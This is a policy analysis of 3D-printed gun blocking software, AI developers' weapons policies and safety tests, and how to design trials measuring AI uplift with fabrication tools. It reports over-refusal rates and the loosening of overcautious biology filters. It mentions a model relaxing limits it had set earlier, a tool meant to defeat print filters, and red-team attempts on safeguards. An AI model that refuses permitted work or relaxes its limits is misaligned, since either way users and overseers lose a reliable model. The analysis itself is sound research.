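The simplest method is to check each file against a list of known gun files. The software calculates a short code, called a fingerprint, from the file's contents and looks for it on the list. This rarely confuses one file with another, but it will block a harmless part that someone has listed by mistake, such as an ordinary screw that came in the same folder as a gun design. The main weakness is that the list covers only files that someone has already found and added. A changed file has a different fingerprint even if the printed object would be almost the same.

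The other method is shape recognition. The software measures features of the object, such as its proportions and the position of its holes, and calculates how closely they match those of parts in a library. Solomon Diamond, an engineering professor at Dartmouth College, told Lieb that the idea is a bit like a phone app that identifies trees or flowers from a photograph. The software can recognise a part that isn't in the library, but it needs a threshold for how similar an object must be before it is blocked. A stricter filter will miss fewer gun parts but block more harmless objects.

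No cut-off removes both kinds of error, because similar shapes can have different uses. Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Lieb that harmless pipes can look like gun parts, and that an S-shaped wall hanger can resemble a part that makes a gun fire automatically. In Liu and colleagues' study of harmful shapes, the best filter for finished shapes correctly classified only about two-thirds of harmless look-alikes.

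Better shape recognition can't determine whether a part is legal, because a licensed manufacturer may be allowed to make a part that an unlicensed neighbour may not, and the same part may be legal in one state and illegal in the next. Schwaar notes that printer manufacturers may have to build legal distinctions into their software before courts have settled them. O'Connor thought the federal rule wasn't clear enough about when an unfinished part becomes a firearm, and a programmer would have to express the same kind of distinction as a number.

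A list of the 1,000 or so gun design files that Schaufelbühl and colleagues found would be manageable, but AI makes such a list less effective because it can quickly produce new versions, each needing its own entry. Shape recognition should work better, because a part that has to fit factory-made components can vary only so much. A shape filter might have caught Wilson's AI-designed WASP pistol because it resembles the Liberator. But opponents of the laws have released a tool meant to defeat this kind of matching.

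People who know the industry disagree about whether the technology is ready. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, which develops shape-search software, told Lieb that it is mature and ready for this problem. NRA-ILA's *California* (2026), from the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, cites 3D-printing professionals who say that blocking technology does not exist and cannot be built.

Software that finds similar parts in a company's catalogue already exists, but an engineer can check its results and discard the wrong matches. A home printer has to accept or refuse each job by itself. To judge whether a printer can do this, New York's panel will need to know how often the software wrongly blocks ordinary prints as well as how many gun parts it catches.

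### The case for blocking

Supporters of software that blocks gun printing think it can be useful without stopping everyone. Laws against printing guns are hard to enforce at home, but a printer that refuses the job might deter a curious teenager or someone acting on impulse. These are also the people least likely to know how to make a gun another way. Barros Farrar describes this as a bet that added difficulty will deter some people, and notes that earlier laws have changed behaviour by removing the easy options.

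The history of homemade guns gives some support to the idea that fewer are made when making them is harder. Printed guns stayed rare while they were awkward to make, and police recovered fewer Polymer80 guns once kits became harder to buy. Technology that blocks printers from making guns might drive some people to other sources, as the decline of kits seems to have done, but a 14-year-old has fewer other sources than an adult.

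Everytown cites recent California cases as evidence that the problem is growing. Police found 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns and two printers in an 18-year-old's bedroom in San Jose. An investigation in San Diego involved a 16-year-old accused of supplying guns. In Felton, police recovered 38 ghost guns, some printed, and two printers from a convicted felon's home.

These cases show why supporters want action, but they are weaker evidence that blocking would work. Someone who has put in the effort to make 27 guns may not give up when a new printer blocks a job.

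In an invented example, 70 casual users would each print one gun and 30 determined people would each print ten, for a total of 370. If blocking software stops half the casual users and none of the others, the number of people printing guns falls by 35%, but the number of guns falls by only 9%. Supporters could reasonably think this worthwhile, especially if many of the 35 people stopped are children. The number of guns would fall much further if the software also stopped some of the heavy producers, but nobody knows yet whether it would.

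The coalition behind AB 2047 included police chiefs, teachers, doctors and the city of Los Angeles. The printing industry's support was more grudging. Bill Decker's Association of 3D Printing backed the New York and California measures, but Decker told Lieb that "it's not going to work" and called the effort more of a political statement. He expects criminals to find other ways to make guns.

### The case against blocking

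False alarms would disrupt large print farms much more than people who print occasionally. Suppose the software wrongly refused one harmless job in 200. Someone who prints 200 objects a year would have about one refused, a small annoyance if there is a quick way to appeal. A print farm with 15,000 machines, each doing two jobs a day, would have 150 refusals a day to resolve. This may help explain why the California Senate's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* lists an aerospace company among the bill's opponents, alongside community workshops and software freedom groups.

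The software also has to examine every print, even though hardly any are guns. EFF argues that users would have to either send their designs to a company's servers or use only the manufacturer's software, which would need regular online updates. Either arrangement could expose an inventor's unfinished product or an artist's private work. A printer could in principle check designs itself and download updates without sending anything back. That would protect privacy better, but neither New York's panel nor ASTM has to choose such a system.

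Critics also worry about what governments or companies might block next. Barros Farrar mentions printed whistles used in protests against immigration enforcement, spare parts whose designs a manufacturer wants to control, and fan art, though she says there are no current plans to extend blocking beyond guns. The concern is reasonable because adding to an existing library would be much easier than setting up the system was, but a legislature could limit the library to guns.

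Rules that require blocking software are harder to apply to open-source printers, because volunteers publish the designs and control software, and anyone may inspect and change them. A large company can buy blocking software and test each model, but a volunteer project may have no money for this, and often has no one who could take legal responsibility for a printer that a stranger has assembled at home. Ignoring these printers would leave a gap in the rules, while treating every volunteer as a manufacturer could shut down projects that have nothing to do with guns.

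Gun-rights groups object to the aim as well as the method. John Commerford of NRA-ILA told Lieb that homemade guns are an American tradition as old as the country and that these laws restrict only people who obey the law. In New York this is mainly an argument against the ban on making ghost guns, since the printer would be blocking something that is already a felony. The objection is stronger in states where people may legally print a gun. Barros Farrar expects manufacturers to put the software in printers everywhere because New York and California are such big markets, which would subject people in the other states to a restriction their own legislators never passed.

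O'Connor's ruling gives these groups a new argument, although it does not apply to state laws or to printers. Schwaar says it raises the questions of whether a state may use technology to stop people making guns at home, and whether software can be required to apply a distinction that a judge found too vague for people to follow. Barros Farrar thinks New York has a stronger legal position than ATF had because the state's legislature passed the law. That helps against the claim that an agency exceeded its powers, a claim the Supreme Court rejected in 2025, but a legislature must also respect the Second Amendment.

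Even if the laws survive in court, they will take years to affect most printers, because they apply to new sales. If owners replaced a fifth of their printers each year, half of all printers would have the software about three years after the start date. People who want to print guns would probably be among the last to replace theirs.

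## What do AI developers forbid and test for?

AI developers can intervene while a user is still designing a part, whereas blocking software on a printer acts only when someone tries to print it. The developers' rules also already apply to existing customers. Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid people to use their models to design weapons, including ordinary guns. Their formal risk tests focus on cyberattacks and on weapons that could kill thousands of people, so they provide little evidence of how much the models help with a gun or a drone.

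### What the usage policies ban

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the most detailed rules. It bans using Claude models to "develop, produce, modify, design, or test weapons", which covers pistols as well as bombs. Users also may not turn other hardware into a weapon, put weapons on drones or vehicles, or evade export controls to acquire or transfer weapons. Some of this detail seems to be recent, because wording from May 2026 in the archive ConductAtlas refers more generally to "weaponization and delivery processes". The policy also applies to people who use Claude through another company's product, such as a text-to-CAD service.

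Anthropic forbids users to "illegally" acquire, sell or transfer weapons, but its ban on designing and modifying them omits that word. Under a literal reading, a licensed gunsmith could ask Claude for help with buying a rifle but not with altering one. The gunsmith could still use Claude for accounting, because Anthropic doesn't exclude whole industries. Anthropic can also agree to different terms with government customers.

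Separate rules, meant to prevent accidents, apply when Claude controls machinery that could injure someone and no human approves its instructions. A qualified person must be able to watch the machine and stop it, and the machine must enforce its own limits on things like speed and temperature. These rules don't apply if a qualified person checks the toolpath (the route a cutter follows) before the machine runs it, but the weapons ban still applies.

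OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, cover the subject in one line, which prohibits "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and explosives). "Procurement" would literally include a legal purchase from a gun shop, though OpenAI probably doesn't mean that. OpenAI can grant exceptions to particular partners, and police and national security agencies need its approval.

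Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is less specific and doesn't mention weapons. It prohibits content that facilitates violence or illegal activity, such as instructions for obtaining regulated goods, so what it forbids depends largely on the law where the user lives. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. A 2024 version of Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* is stricter and lists "guides for building weapons" among the outputs Gemini should avoid.

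A company also has to enforce its rules. In Liu and colleagues' study, the two commercial image-to-3D services flagged almost none of the harmful requests.

### Which weapons have formal thresholds

Leading developers set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Their system cards, documents about a new model's abilities and risks, report how the model compares with these thresholds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with stricter and looser safeguards respectively, and describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

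A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the few experts whose skill is needed to develop a new weapon of this kind. Anthropic admits that it is hard to be certain, but treats the model as having reached CB-1. It judges that the model falls short of CB-2.

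To reach these judgments, Anthropic had specialists work through long scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. A 0 means the model provided nothing beyond a textbook or a simple search, and a 4 means it provided insight that few experts in the world could. The median rating from the biologists was 2. Two chemistry experts thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. Because the scale starts from what a search would provide, the ratings are an attempt to measure uplift, but they rely on experts' opinions instead of a comparison group.

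Anthropic ran similar exercises on the newer Mythos 5.2. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished the task in 16 hours without the model, and in another, 14 of 16 said the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes these results and agrees that the model hasn't reached CB-2, but argues that Anthropic should make clear what result would have crossed the threshold. So even a formal threshold can leave much to the company's judgment.

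The closest thing to a threshold for conventional weapons is in the part of the Fable 5.1 card on automated research. That threshold covers AI that could do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-level research teams, and Anthropic gives weapons development as one example of a field where that would be dangerous. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the threshold because it had not doubled the pace of the company's own AI progress for a sustained period and was not close to replacing its researchers. Both reasons concern AI research, and neither shows how well the model would design a missile. The threshold is also more relevant to state programmes and arms companies than to individuals with 3D printers.

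Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's similar conclusion about Mythos 5.2. He cites an estimate from the evaluation group METR that AI has made research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and perhaps up to three times as fast. His objection is also about AI research, so it doesn't answer the question about weapons.

For guns and drones, that leaves refusal tests, in which the developer sends the model harmful requests and counts how often it declines or redirects them. Anthropic used prompts in seven languages from 16 areas of its usage policy. Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of them without a system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives a model) and to 99.53% with the one used on the Claude website. These percentages combine all 16 areas, so they don't show how the model responded to requests about guns. They also don't show whether a harmful answer would have helped anyone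 make something that worked.

The card includes one test involving CAD, *BenchCAD*, which Anthropic lists among tests of the model's general abilities. The contents pages of the 210-page card list no test in which anyone made an object, and none about drones. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic advertises that the model designed three working electronic devices from scratch before its release. The extra safeguards the announcement describes for Fable 5.2 are for cybersecurity and biology.

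OpenAI and Google have similar priorities. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview*, GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. The September 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, and AI that might resist human control. Neither version has a threshold for firearms or drones.

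The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, reinforces these choices. Companies can sign it to help show that their most capable models comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic says its compliance framework covers the code. The code names four systemic risks, or dangers that could spread widely enough to affect society as a whole. The table compares them with the Fable 5.1 card.

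| Risk | European code | September 2026 system card |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Named | Two thresholds, expert trials and automated tests |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Named, together with chemical and biological weapons | No separate capability test in the contents |
| Loss of control over AI | Named | Alignment and autonomy assessments |
| Cyberattacks | Named | Capability tests and attempts to defeat the safeguards |
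| Harmful manipulation | Named | A threshold and tests of influence campaigns |
| Guns, drones and other conventional weapons | Not named | Refusal tests based on the usage policy; weapons development is an example under automated research |

The code also requires companies to look for other large-scale risks, including risks to public safety. A company could decide that AI-assisted gunmaking is one of them, but it doesn't have to.

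### Why the tests concentrate on mass-casualty weapons

The main reason is the number of people a single attack could kill. Suppose a biological attack that would kill 100,000 people had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected toll would be 100 deaths a year, and if AI doubled the chance, it would add another 100. If homemade guns killed 500 people a year, AI would have to increase those deaths by 20% to do as much harm, which seems unlikely when people can already download tested gun designs.

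The argument's weakness is that the right priority depends on how much AI changes each risk as well as on how bad the worst event would be. With the same invented numbers, if AI raised the chance of the biological attack by only 10%, it would add 10 expected deaths a year, as would a 2% rise in gun deaths. Developers have tried to measure AI's effect on the risk from biological weapons, but for guns they have published refusal rates, which can't show whether AI raises deaths by 0%, 2% or 20%.

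A second reason to concentrate on catastrophes is that a government can respond to a gradual rise in printed guns, whereas a successful biological attack might kill a great many people before anyone could learn from it. That is a good reason to test for biological weapons first, but a less convincing one for not testing for conventional weapons at all. Police counts of guns don't record whether AI helped to design them, so a rise caused by AI could look the same as one caused by cheaper printers.

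Once Anthropic treats a model as having reached CB-1, it adds real-time automated filters, controls on who can be exempted from them, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and security against theft of the model. The cost of applying all of these to questions about rifles would be hard to justify, but a company could measure how much its model helps beginners without promising the same safeguards.

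Outside researchers could do some of this work, but they may need permission. OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" but allows model evaluation and benchmarking. It isn't clear which rule would apply to someone testing whether GPT-6 Astra could help a novice make a gun.

### What company rules can't reach

Anthropic enforces its policy by monitoring use and warning users, limiting their access or closing their accounts. None of this works for an open-weight model running on a user's own computer, because the developer can't see the requests and there is no account to close. A licence can prohibit weapons design, but the developer would have to learn about a violation some other way.

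The best open-weight model in the *MUSE* test was much worse at design than GPT-6 Astra. Restrictions on the leading commercial models may therefore keep the best design help from some people until open-weight models catch up.

Other developers, such as Wilson with GatGPT, want their users to design weapons. A defence contractor could have a lawful reason to build a similar system. Anthropic and OpenAI can refuse to supply such systems, but they can't stop somebody building one on an open-weight model. A government that wants to restrict these systems needs a law, and then has to decide whether the design files they produce are speech.

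Ordinary engineering requests are the hardest to judge. A user who asks for a drone bracket doesn't have to say what it will carry, and most people who want one are probably mounting a camera. An AI developer has an advantage over a printing company because its model processes the whole conversation, including any explanation the user gives of what the part is for. But the user can lie, and a strict filter would turn away many hobbyists.

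Models also have trouble judging consistently over a long conversation. Anthropic found that its model sometimes helped before establishing what a user intended, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier. These tests weren't about CAD, but the problem could matter there because designs are revised repeatedly.

Outsiders have looked hard for such weaknesses in the cybersecurity safeguards. One contractor tested Fable 5.1 for about 74 hours, making more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal way past the safeguards and never got a complete working attack from that model alone. The card's contents list no comparable attempt for gun or drone designs, so readers can't assume that the safeguards for those designs are equally strong.

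### What refusals cost

A model that refuses too much is a nuisance to people doing legitimate work, and Anthropic also tests for this, using harmless requests that sound sensitive. Fable 5.1 refused none of them without a system prompt and 0.34% on the Claude website. The website's instructions therefore eliminated most of the harmful answers but caused the model to refuse about one in 300 of these harmless requests.

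Whether that is a good trade depends on what people ask. If there were 1,000 sensitive but harmless requests for every harmful one, the instructions would cause about 70 unnecessary refusals for each harmful answer they prevented. Almost anyone would accept that to stop a biological weapon. The trade is much more debatable if the harmful answer would have described a gun part whose design is already online, particularly since Anthropic's graders were strict about what they counted as harmful.

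These tests left out some of the automated filters in Anthropic's products, so customers may get more refusals than the figures show. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests. Two months later, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), it cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. The size of the cut suggests that the original filter had blocked a lot of work that Anthropic was willing to allow. Anthropic continued to block dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

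Biologists can also apply for looser safeguards, but the two verification programmes Anthropic names are for life sciences and cybersecurity, and neither would much help a gunsmith repairing an old rifle or an engineer designing a part for a licensed manufacturer. Historians should have fewer problems, because explaining how the Polish resistance made submachine guns is different from designing one, though a filter that reacts to the subject could still block their requests. Google's exception for educational and documentary work covers their work more directly than the other two policies do.

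Police may need help identifying the parts they seize, especially where printed guns are new. OpenAI requires them to get approval before using its models for this. Anthropic allows law enforcement agencies to use its models for legal research and analysis, but not to suggest whom to investigate, arrest or charge. Asking whether a piece of printed plastic is a gun frame may fall into both the allowed and the forbidden category, because the answer could determine whether there is a crime to investigate.

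## How should the combination be tested?

Most of the AI companies' tests are isolated evaluations, which examine an AI model alone, usually by what it writes. A combined evaluation gives people both the AI and the equipment and checks whether they can finish the whole task. Isolated evaluations are cheaper, and a company can repeat them on every new model, but they can overstate or understate how much the model helps someone using the equipment.

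### How an isolated test can mislead

Two biology studies from February 2026 give the clearest case of computer-based tests overstating how much AI helps with physical work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices did tasks on a computer, such as multiple-choice questions and programming. Those with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), novices worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

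The comparison is rough because the people, tasks and models differed, but it suggests that answering questions correctly on a screen is a poor predictor of being able to do the work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes a 2025 study that found a similar problem in AI agents operating an atomic-force microscope, which maps a surface by moving a tiny probe over it. Skill at answering questions about the field did not reliably translate into competence in the laboratory.

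In electronics, *PCEval* (2026) finds that models can write code and work out a circuit's logic, but struggle to place the components on a breadboard, the plug-in board that students use for prototypes. *PCEval* is automated, so cheap tests can find some weaknesses at physical tasks if their designers look for them.

It is easier to miss that a trial has understated the effect of AI advice than that it has overstated it. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells a beginner that a cupboard latch broke because its arm was too thin. A beginner with a saw and a file has to start again and may give up, while one with a 3D printer can change a number in the design and have a new latch by the evening. The same advice helps the person with the printer more, so a trial that gave it only to people with hand tools would find a modest effect and miss the larger effect for people with printers.

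### A trial with four groups

Researchers could measure the combined effect by randomly assigning beginners to four groups: neither AI nor a machine, AI only, a machine only, and both. Everyone can use search engines and existing files, so the group with neither shows what beginners can already do without AI or a machine. People without a machine may use hand tools, because otherwise nearly all of them would fail and the trial would show only that the task requires equipment.

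The table gives invented success rates for one task.

| | No machine | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4% | 20% |
| AI | 8% | 50% |

The interaction is how much more AI adds for people who have a machine than for people who don't:

Interaction = both − machine only − AI only + neither = 50 − 20 − 8 + 4 = 26 percentage points

AI adds 4 points for people with hand tools and 30 points for people with a machine, a difference of 26.

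Some of the 26-point interaction comes from multiplication alone, as in the model of separate stages. AI doubles the success rate of people without a machine. If it also doubled the rate of people with one, from 20% to 40%, the interaction would be 16 points. Only the other 10 points suggest that AI helps people with a machine proportionally more. Researchers should therefore report ratios as well as points, though points matter more for public safety because they measure how many more people would succeed.

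With 50 people in each group, the 95% margin of error on the interaction is about 20 points, because it combines the uncertainty in all four percentages. A measured interaction of 26 points would therefore be compatible with a true value anywhere from 6 to 46. With 100 people in each group, the margin falls to about 14 points. Uplift among people with machines is easier to measure because it needs only two groups. With 50 people in each, the 30-point uplift would have a margin of about 18 points.

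A smaller interaction requires a much bigger trial. If 37% of the people with both AI assistance and desktop fabrication succeeded instead of 50%, the interaction would be 13 percentage points. Researchers would need about 235 people in each of the four groups, or 940 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting it.

*Compos3D* (2026) used this kind of design in 3D modelling. Beginners tried two ways of producing a model with AI, each with two kinds of input. Each person completed a task in all four conditions, so the study needed fewer people. That would be risky here, because someone who has learned from a chatbot why prints fail can't forget it before doing a task without AI. Each person should therefore belong to only one group.

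Keeping AI away from the groups that aren't meant to use it takes effort. Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots and AI search summaries on both the devices and the network, but 4 of the 76 people in the internet group still reported using AI occasionally. A fabrication trial would be harder to control because some consumer printers now come with features that turn images into 3D models. Researchers could turn these features off to get a clean comparison, or leave them on, which is closer to what buyers have but makes the chatbot's contribution look smaller.

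### Harmless stand-in tasks

Instead of weapons, participants in this trial can make harmless objects that involve the same general stages of design, machine work, assembly and testing. A cupboard latch is fairly easy, with a moving part that has to fit something the participant didn't make. A small hand pump for water is harder, because several parts have to work together and a leak is obvious.

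| Measure | Latch | Water pump |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | Closes on the supplied door without force | Goes together without gaps |
| Function | Holds when someone shakes the door, and opens by hand | Moves a set amount of water in a minute |
| Time | Hours until the first working latch | Hours until the first working pump |
| Retries | Number of latches made | Number of parts remade |
| Help needed | Each hint from a supervisor, and what it was about | The same |

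Researchers should score fit and function separately, because a part can fit easily and then break. To classify near misses, they could use the nine categories of flaw that Faruqi and colleagues developed for AI-generated models. Two experts described every flaw in their own words, then merged the descriptions until no new categories appeared. Researchers should record every flaw, because AI-generated shapes often have several.

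The test should also score partial progress. Hong and colleagues set an easier milestone for each laboratory task and tracked the steps leading to it. Final success rates with and without AI barely differed, but for 21 of the 22 steps, more people completed the step with AI than without it. A trial that counted only working pumps could miss such an effect.

A trial's result can depend on how researchers count hints. In *Effectiveness of machining equipment user guides* (2025), mechanical engineering students loaded a tool into a CNC machine using a paper manual, a video or an augmented-reality headset. They could ask the supervisor for help only if they were completely stuck. A fabrication trial could use the same rule and report success both with and without hints. The supervisor would also have to step in to prevent injuries, but could record those interventions separately.

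The people who test the objects shouldn't know who made them. In the laboratory trial, two couriers collected and mixed the samples so the assessors couldn't tell which group each had come from. This would only partly work for latches, because an assessor can usually see whether a latch was printed or cut by hand, but it could still hide whether the maker had AI.

The trial should run for weeks rather than a day. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, October 2026) estimates that basic manual laboratory techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without, while learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. If fabrication is similar, a one-day trial would mostly measure first-day clumsiness, and AI might look useless because no one had reached the stage where it helps. Even a trial of several weeks would show little about the skills that take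 years.

### Do the results carry over to weapons?

A latch trial can show whether AI helps beginners use a machine to turn a design into a working latch, but it doesn't test the other obstacles people face when making weapons. They may have to buy restricted components, hide what they are doing, and test something that could injure them. The laboratory trial had a similar limit, since its participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain the materials.

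Refusals are another difference between a stand-in trial and a real attempt, because a chatbot will discuss a water pump, but the leading companies' models should refuse to design a gun. The trial therefore probably overstates the help a person would get from those models, though it may be about right for an open-weight model with no working safeguards. Motivation biases the result in the opposite direction, because a paid volunteer can go home after a bad afternoon, while someone who badly wants a gun may keep trying for months.

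Testing several unrelated tasks would show how far the results generalize. If AI had much the same effect on a latch, a pump and a wind-up toy, it would be reasonable to expect something similar for other small mechanisms, but if it helped a great deal with one and not at all with another, there would be no good basis for extrapolating to guns or drones. Hong and colleagues used results from five laboratory tasks to predict AI's effect on a similar one. They estimated a 1.4-fold improvement in the success rate, but the plausible range ran from a 26% reduction to a 2.6-fold increase. A prediction from latches to drones would be even less certain.

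Researchers should decide before the trial who may see what. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assessed the risks of publishing the laboratory results and authorised publication. Two funders each had a representative on the board, and one of those funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI companies. A fabrication trial would need a similar board, preferably with no company able to veto an embarrassing result. As a simple precaution, Liu and colleagues released no printable files with their study of harmful shapes.

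Nearly everything from a latch trial could be public, including the designs. The chat transcripts need more care, because they might reveal general ways of getting more out of a model and because participants have a right to privacy. Approved researchers should still be able to read them, because an outside team that read the laboratory trial's transcripts substantially changed what that trial's result seems to mean.

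### Skilled users and stronger baselines

Beginners are the easiest people to recruit, but hobbyists matter too, because they might use AI to attempt things that no beginner would try. The trial could recruit hobbyists separately and randomly divide them among the same four groups. They would need a harder task, because if 90% can make the latch unaided, AI could raise the success rate by at most 10 percentage points. Hobbyists in the groups without a machine would have to stop using their own printers during the trial, and some would resent that.

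Skill at using AI is separate from skill with machines. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training in using language models, yet 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture. However, neither the number of pictures uploaded nor the amount of AI use predicted success in the one task they analysed this way. An extra group with proper coaching could show whether using AI better would help, or whether the models could offer little more.

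The group without AI should also have the kind of help people can already get without it. In the laboratory trial, that group could read online forums but not post questions. This simulates a person working alone, but people who print guns have often had advice from experienced makers. A stronger baseline would add a tested design file, a good guide and a volunteer who answers questions. If AI helps more than a search engine but no more than the volunteer, it mostly helps people who have nobody to ask. That result would still matter, because there may be many such people.

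Whether a good design is already online has the largest effect on what the trial measures, so half the tasks should involve objects that have one and half should involve objects that don't. Testing only objects without an online design would exaggerate AI's importance for guns, which have plenty of tested designs, while testing only objects with one would understate its importance for controlled parts.

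### The biology trials

The laboratory trial is the best model so far. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions, where they worked without human guidance on tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

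Four people with AI and five without completed the three core tasks. AI looked more useful for growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with it and 55.3% without, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger and significant, with 79.7% succeeding with AI and 62.5% without. People with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, and people with AI thought AI was less useful by the end than they had in the second week.

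So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

The four-group trial could fail in the same way. If the pump is about three times as hard as expected, the success rates might be 1%, 3%, 7% and 17%. The interaction would then be only 8 points, with a margin of error of about 14 points for 50 people per group and 10 for 100, so even the larger trial would be inconclusive. A pilot is needed to estimate the difficulty, because a quick guess could be this far off.

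*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) re-examined one of the core tasks using chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, of whom only 12 (21%) succeeded. This seemed to show that manual skill was the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method, so the success rate at the manual stage could be as high as 41%.

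Much of the wrong advice came from the AI. If all 60 people who requested materials had used the right ones in the right way, and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. This guess is optimistic, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better with their hands. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect future trials to find more uplift.

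The result is dated. Participants had access to models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with the automated safety filters turned off. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. The trial ended about 15 months before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, and today's models are several generations newer than those in the trial.

Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) point towards more uplift. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing, concludes that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a language model, as quoted in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI also found models more helpful than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting experiments. However, only a comparison can show whether novices succeed more often with AI than with a search engine.

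The on-screen study also had limits. Ten people without a science background did the written and multiple-choice tasks over two months, and 47 people with scientific training and programming experience did the longer computer tasks. They could choose from several models, none newer than February 2026. The study found a large effect, a fourfold difference with a 95% range of 2.6 to 6.9, but it measured only the participants' answers.

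### Robots and workshops

Anthropic ran the closest trial in engineering. In August 2025, it randomly split eight employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four and asked them to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the team without it completed six. The team with Claude took about half as long on the tasks that both finished. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself.

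Claude helped most with connecting a computer to the robot and its sensors. Incorrect information online led the team without Claude to abandon the easiest method, and the organisers eventually gave it a hint. The gap between the teams might have been wider without the hint, so tests need to record any hints given. But the team without Claude wrote its control program faster, though the other team's program was easier to use. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects.

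A trial of two teams on one day can't support a general estimate. Because teammates help one another, the sample size is effectively two teams, not eight people. All the participants used Claude every day at work, and those who had to work without it felt its absence. People who had never relied on AI would probably have been less handicapped.

The result was out of date within a year. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated most of the programming tasks in June with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands. The model took 9 minutes 35 seconds on the four tasks that both human teams had finished, compared with 181 minutes for the team that had used Claude Opus 4.1 and 361 minutes for the team without AI. It still couldn't control the ball well enough to fetch it. Opus 4.7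 is now several months behind Anthropic's best models.

Trials closer to fabrication have been small and have left out one half of the combination. The study of CNC guides involved a machine but no AI. *Compos3D* had beginners design things with AI, but compared features of the design tools. Neither Faruqi and colleagues' test with novices nor the user test of *PR-CAD* had a group working without AI. The *PR-CAD* test also covered only design and used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model.

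| Study | People | Comparison | AI tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial, 2025 | 153 novices | AI and internet, or internet only | Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and others | 5.2% and 6.6% finished the core tasks |
| On-screen biology, 2026 | 57 novices | AI or internet only | Several models | About four times as accurate with AI |
| Robot trial, 2025 | 8 staff in two teams | With or without Claude | Claude Opus 4.1 | 7 and 6 of 8 tasks; half the time on shared tasks |
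| Robot repeat, 2026 | None | Model alone, against the 2025 teams | Claude Opus 4.7 | About 19 times as fast as the team with Claude |

Everyone in both the laboratory trial and the 2025 robot trial had the equipment, so these trials correspond to the two groups with machines in the four-group design. They can't show whether AI matters more to people who have equipment than to people who don't.

### Tests of whole systems

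An agent can now do much of what participants in such a trial would do. In a whole-system test, researchers would describe a broken latch in ordinary language and give the agent design software, a simulator and an ordering tool. Then they would count how often a working latch arrived. The tool could send orders to a mock supplier at first, and later to a real company that had agreed to take part.

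Removing one tool at a time would show which ones matter. If the success rate fell sharply when the agent lost the ordering tool, for instance, checks by manufacturing services would be a good safeguard. If success depended on the simulator, testing the language model alone would badly understate what the system can do.

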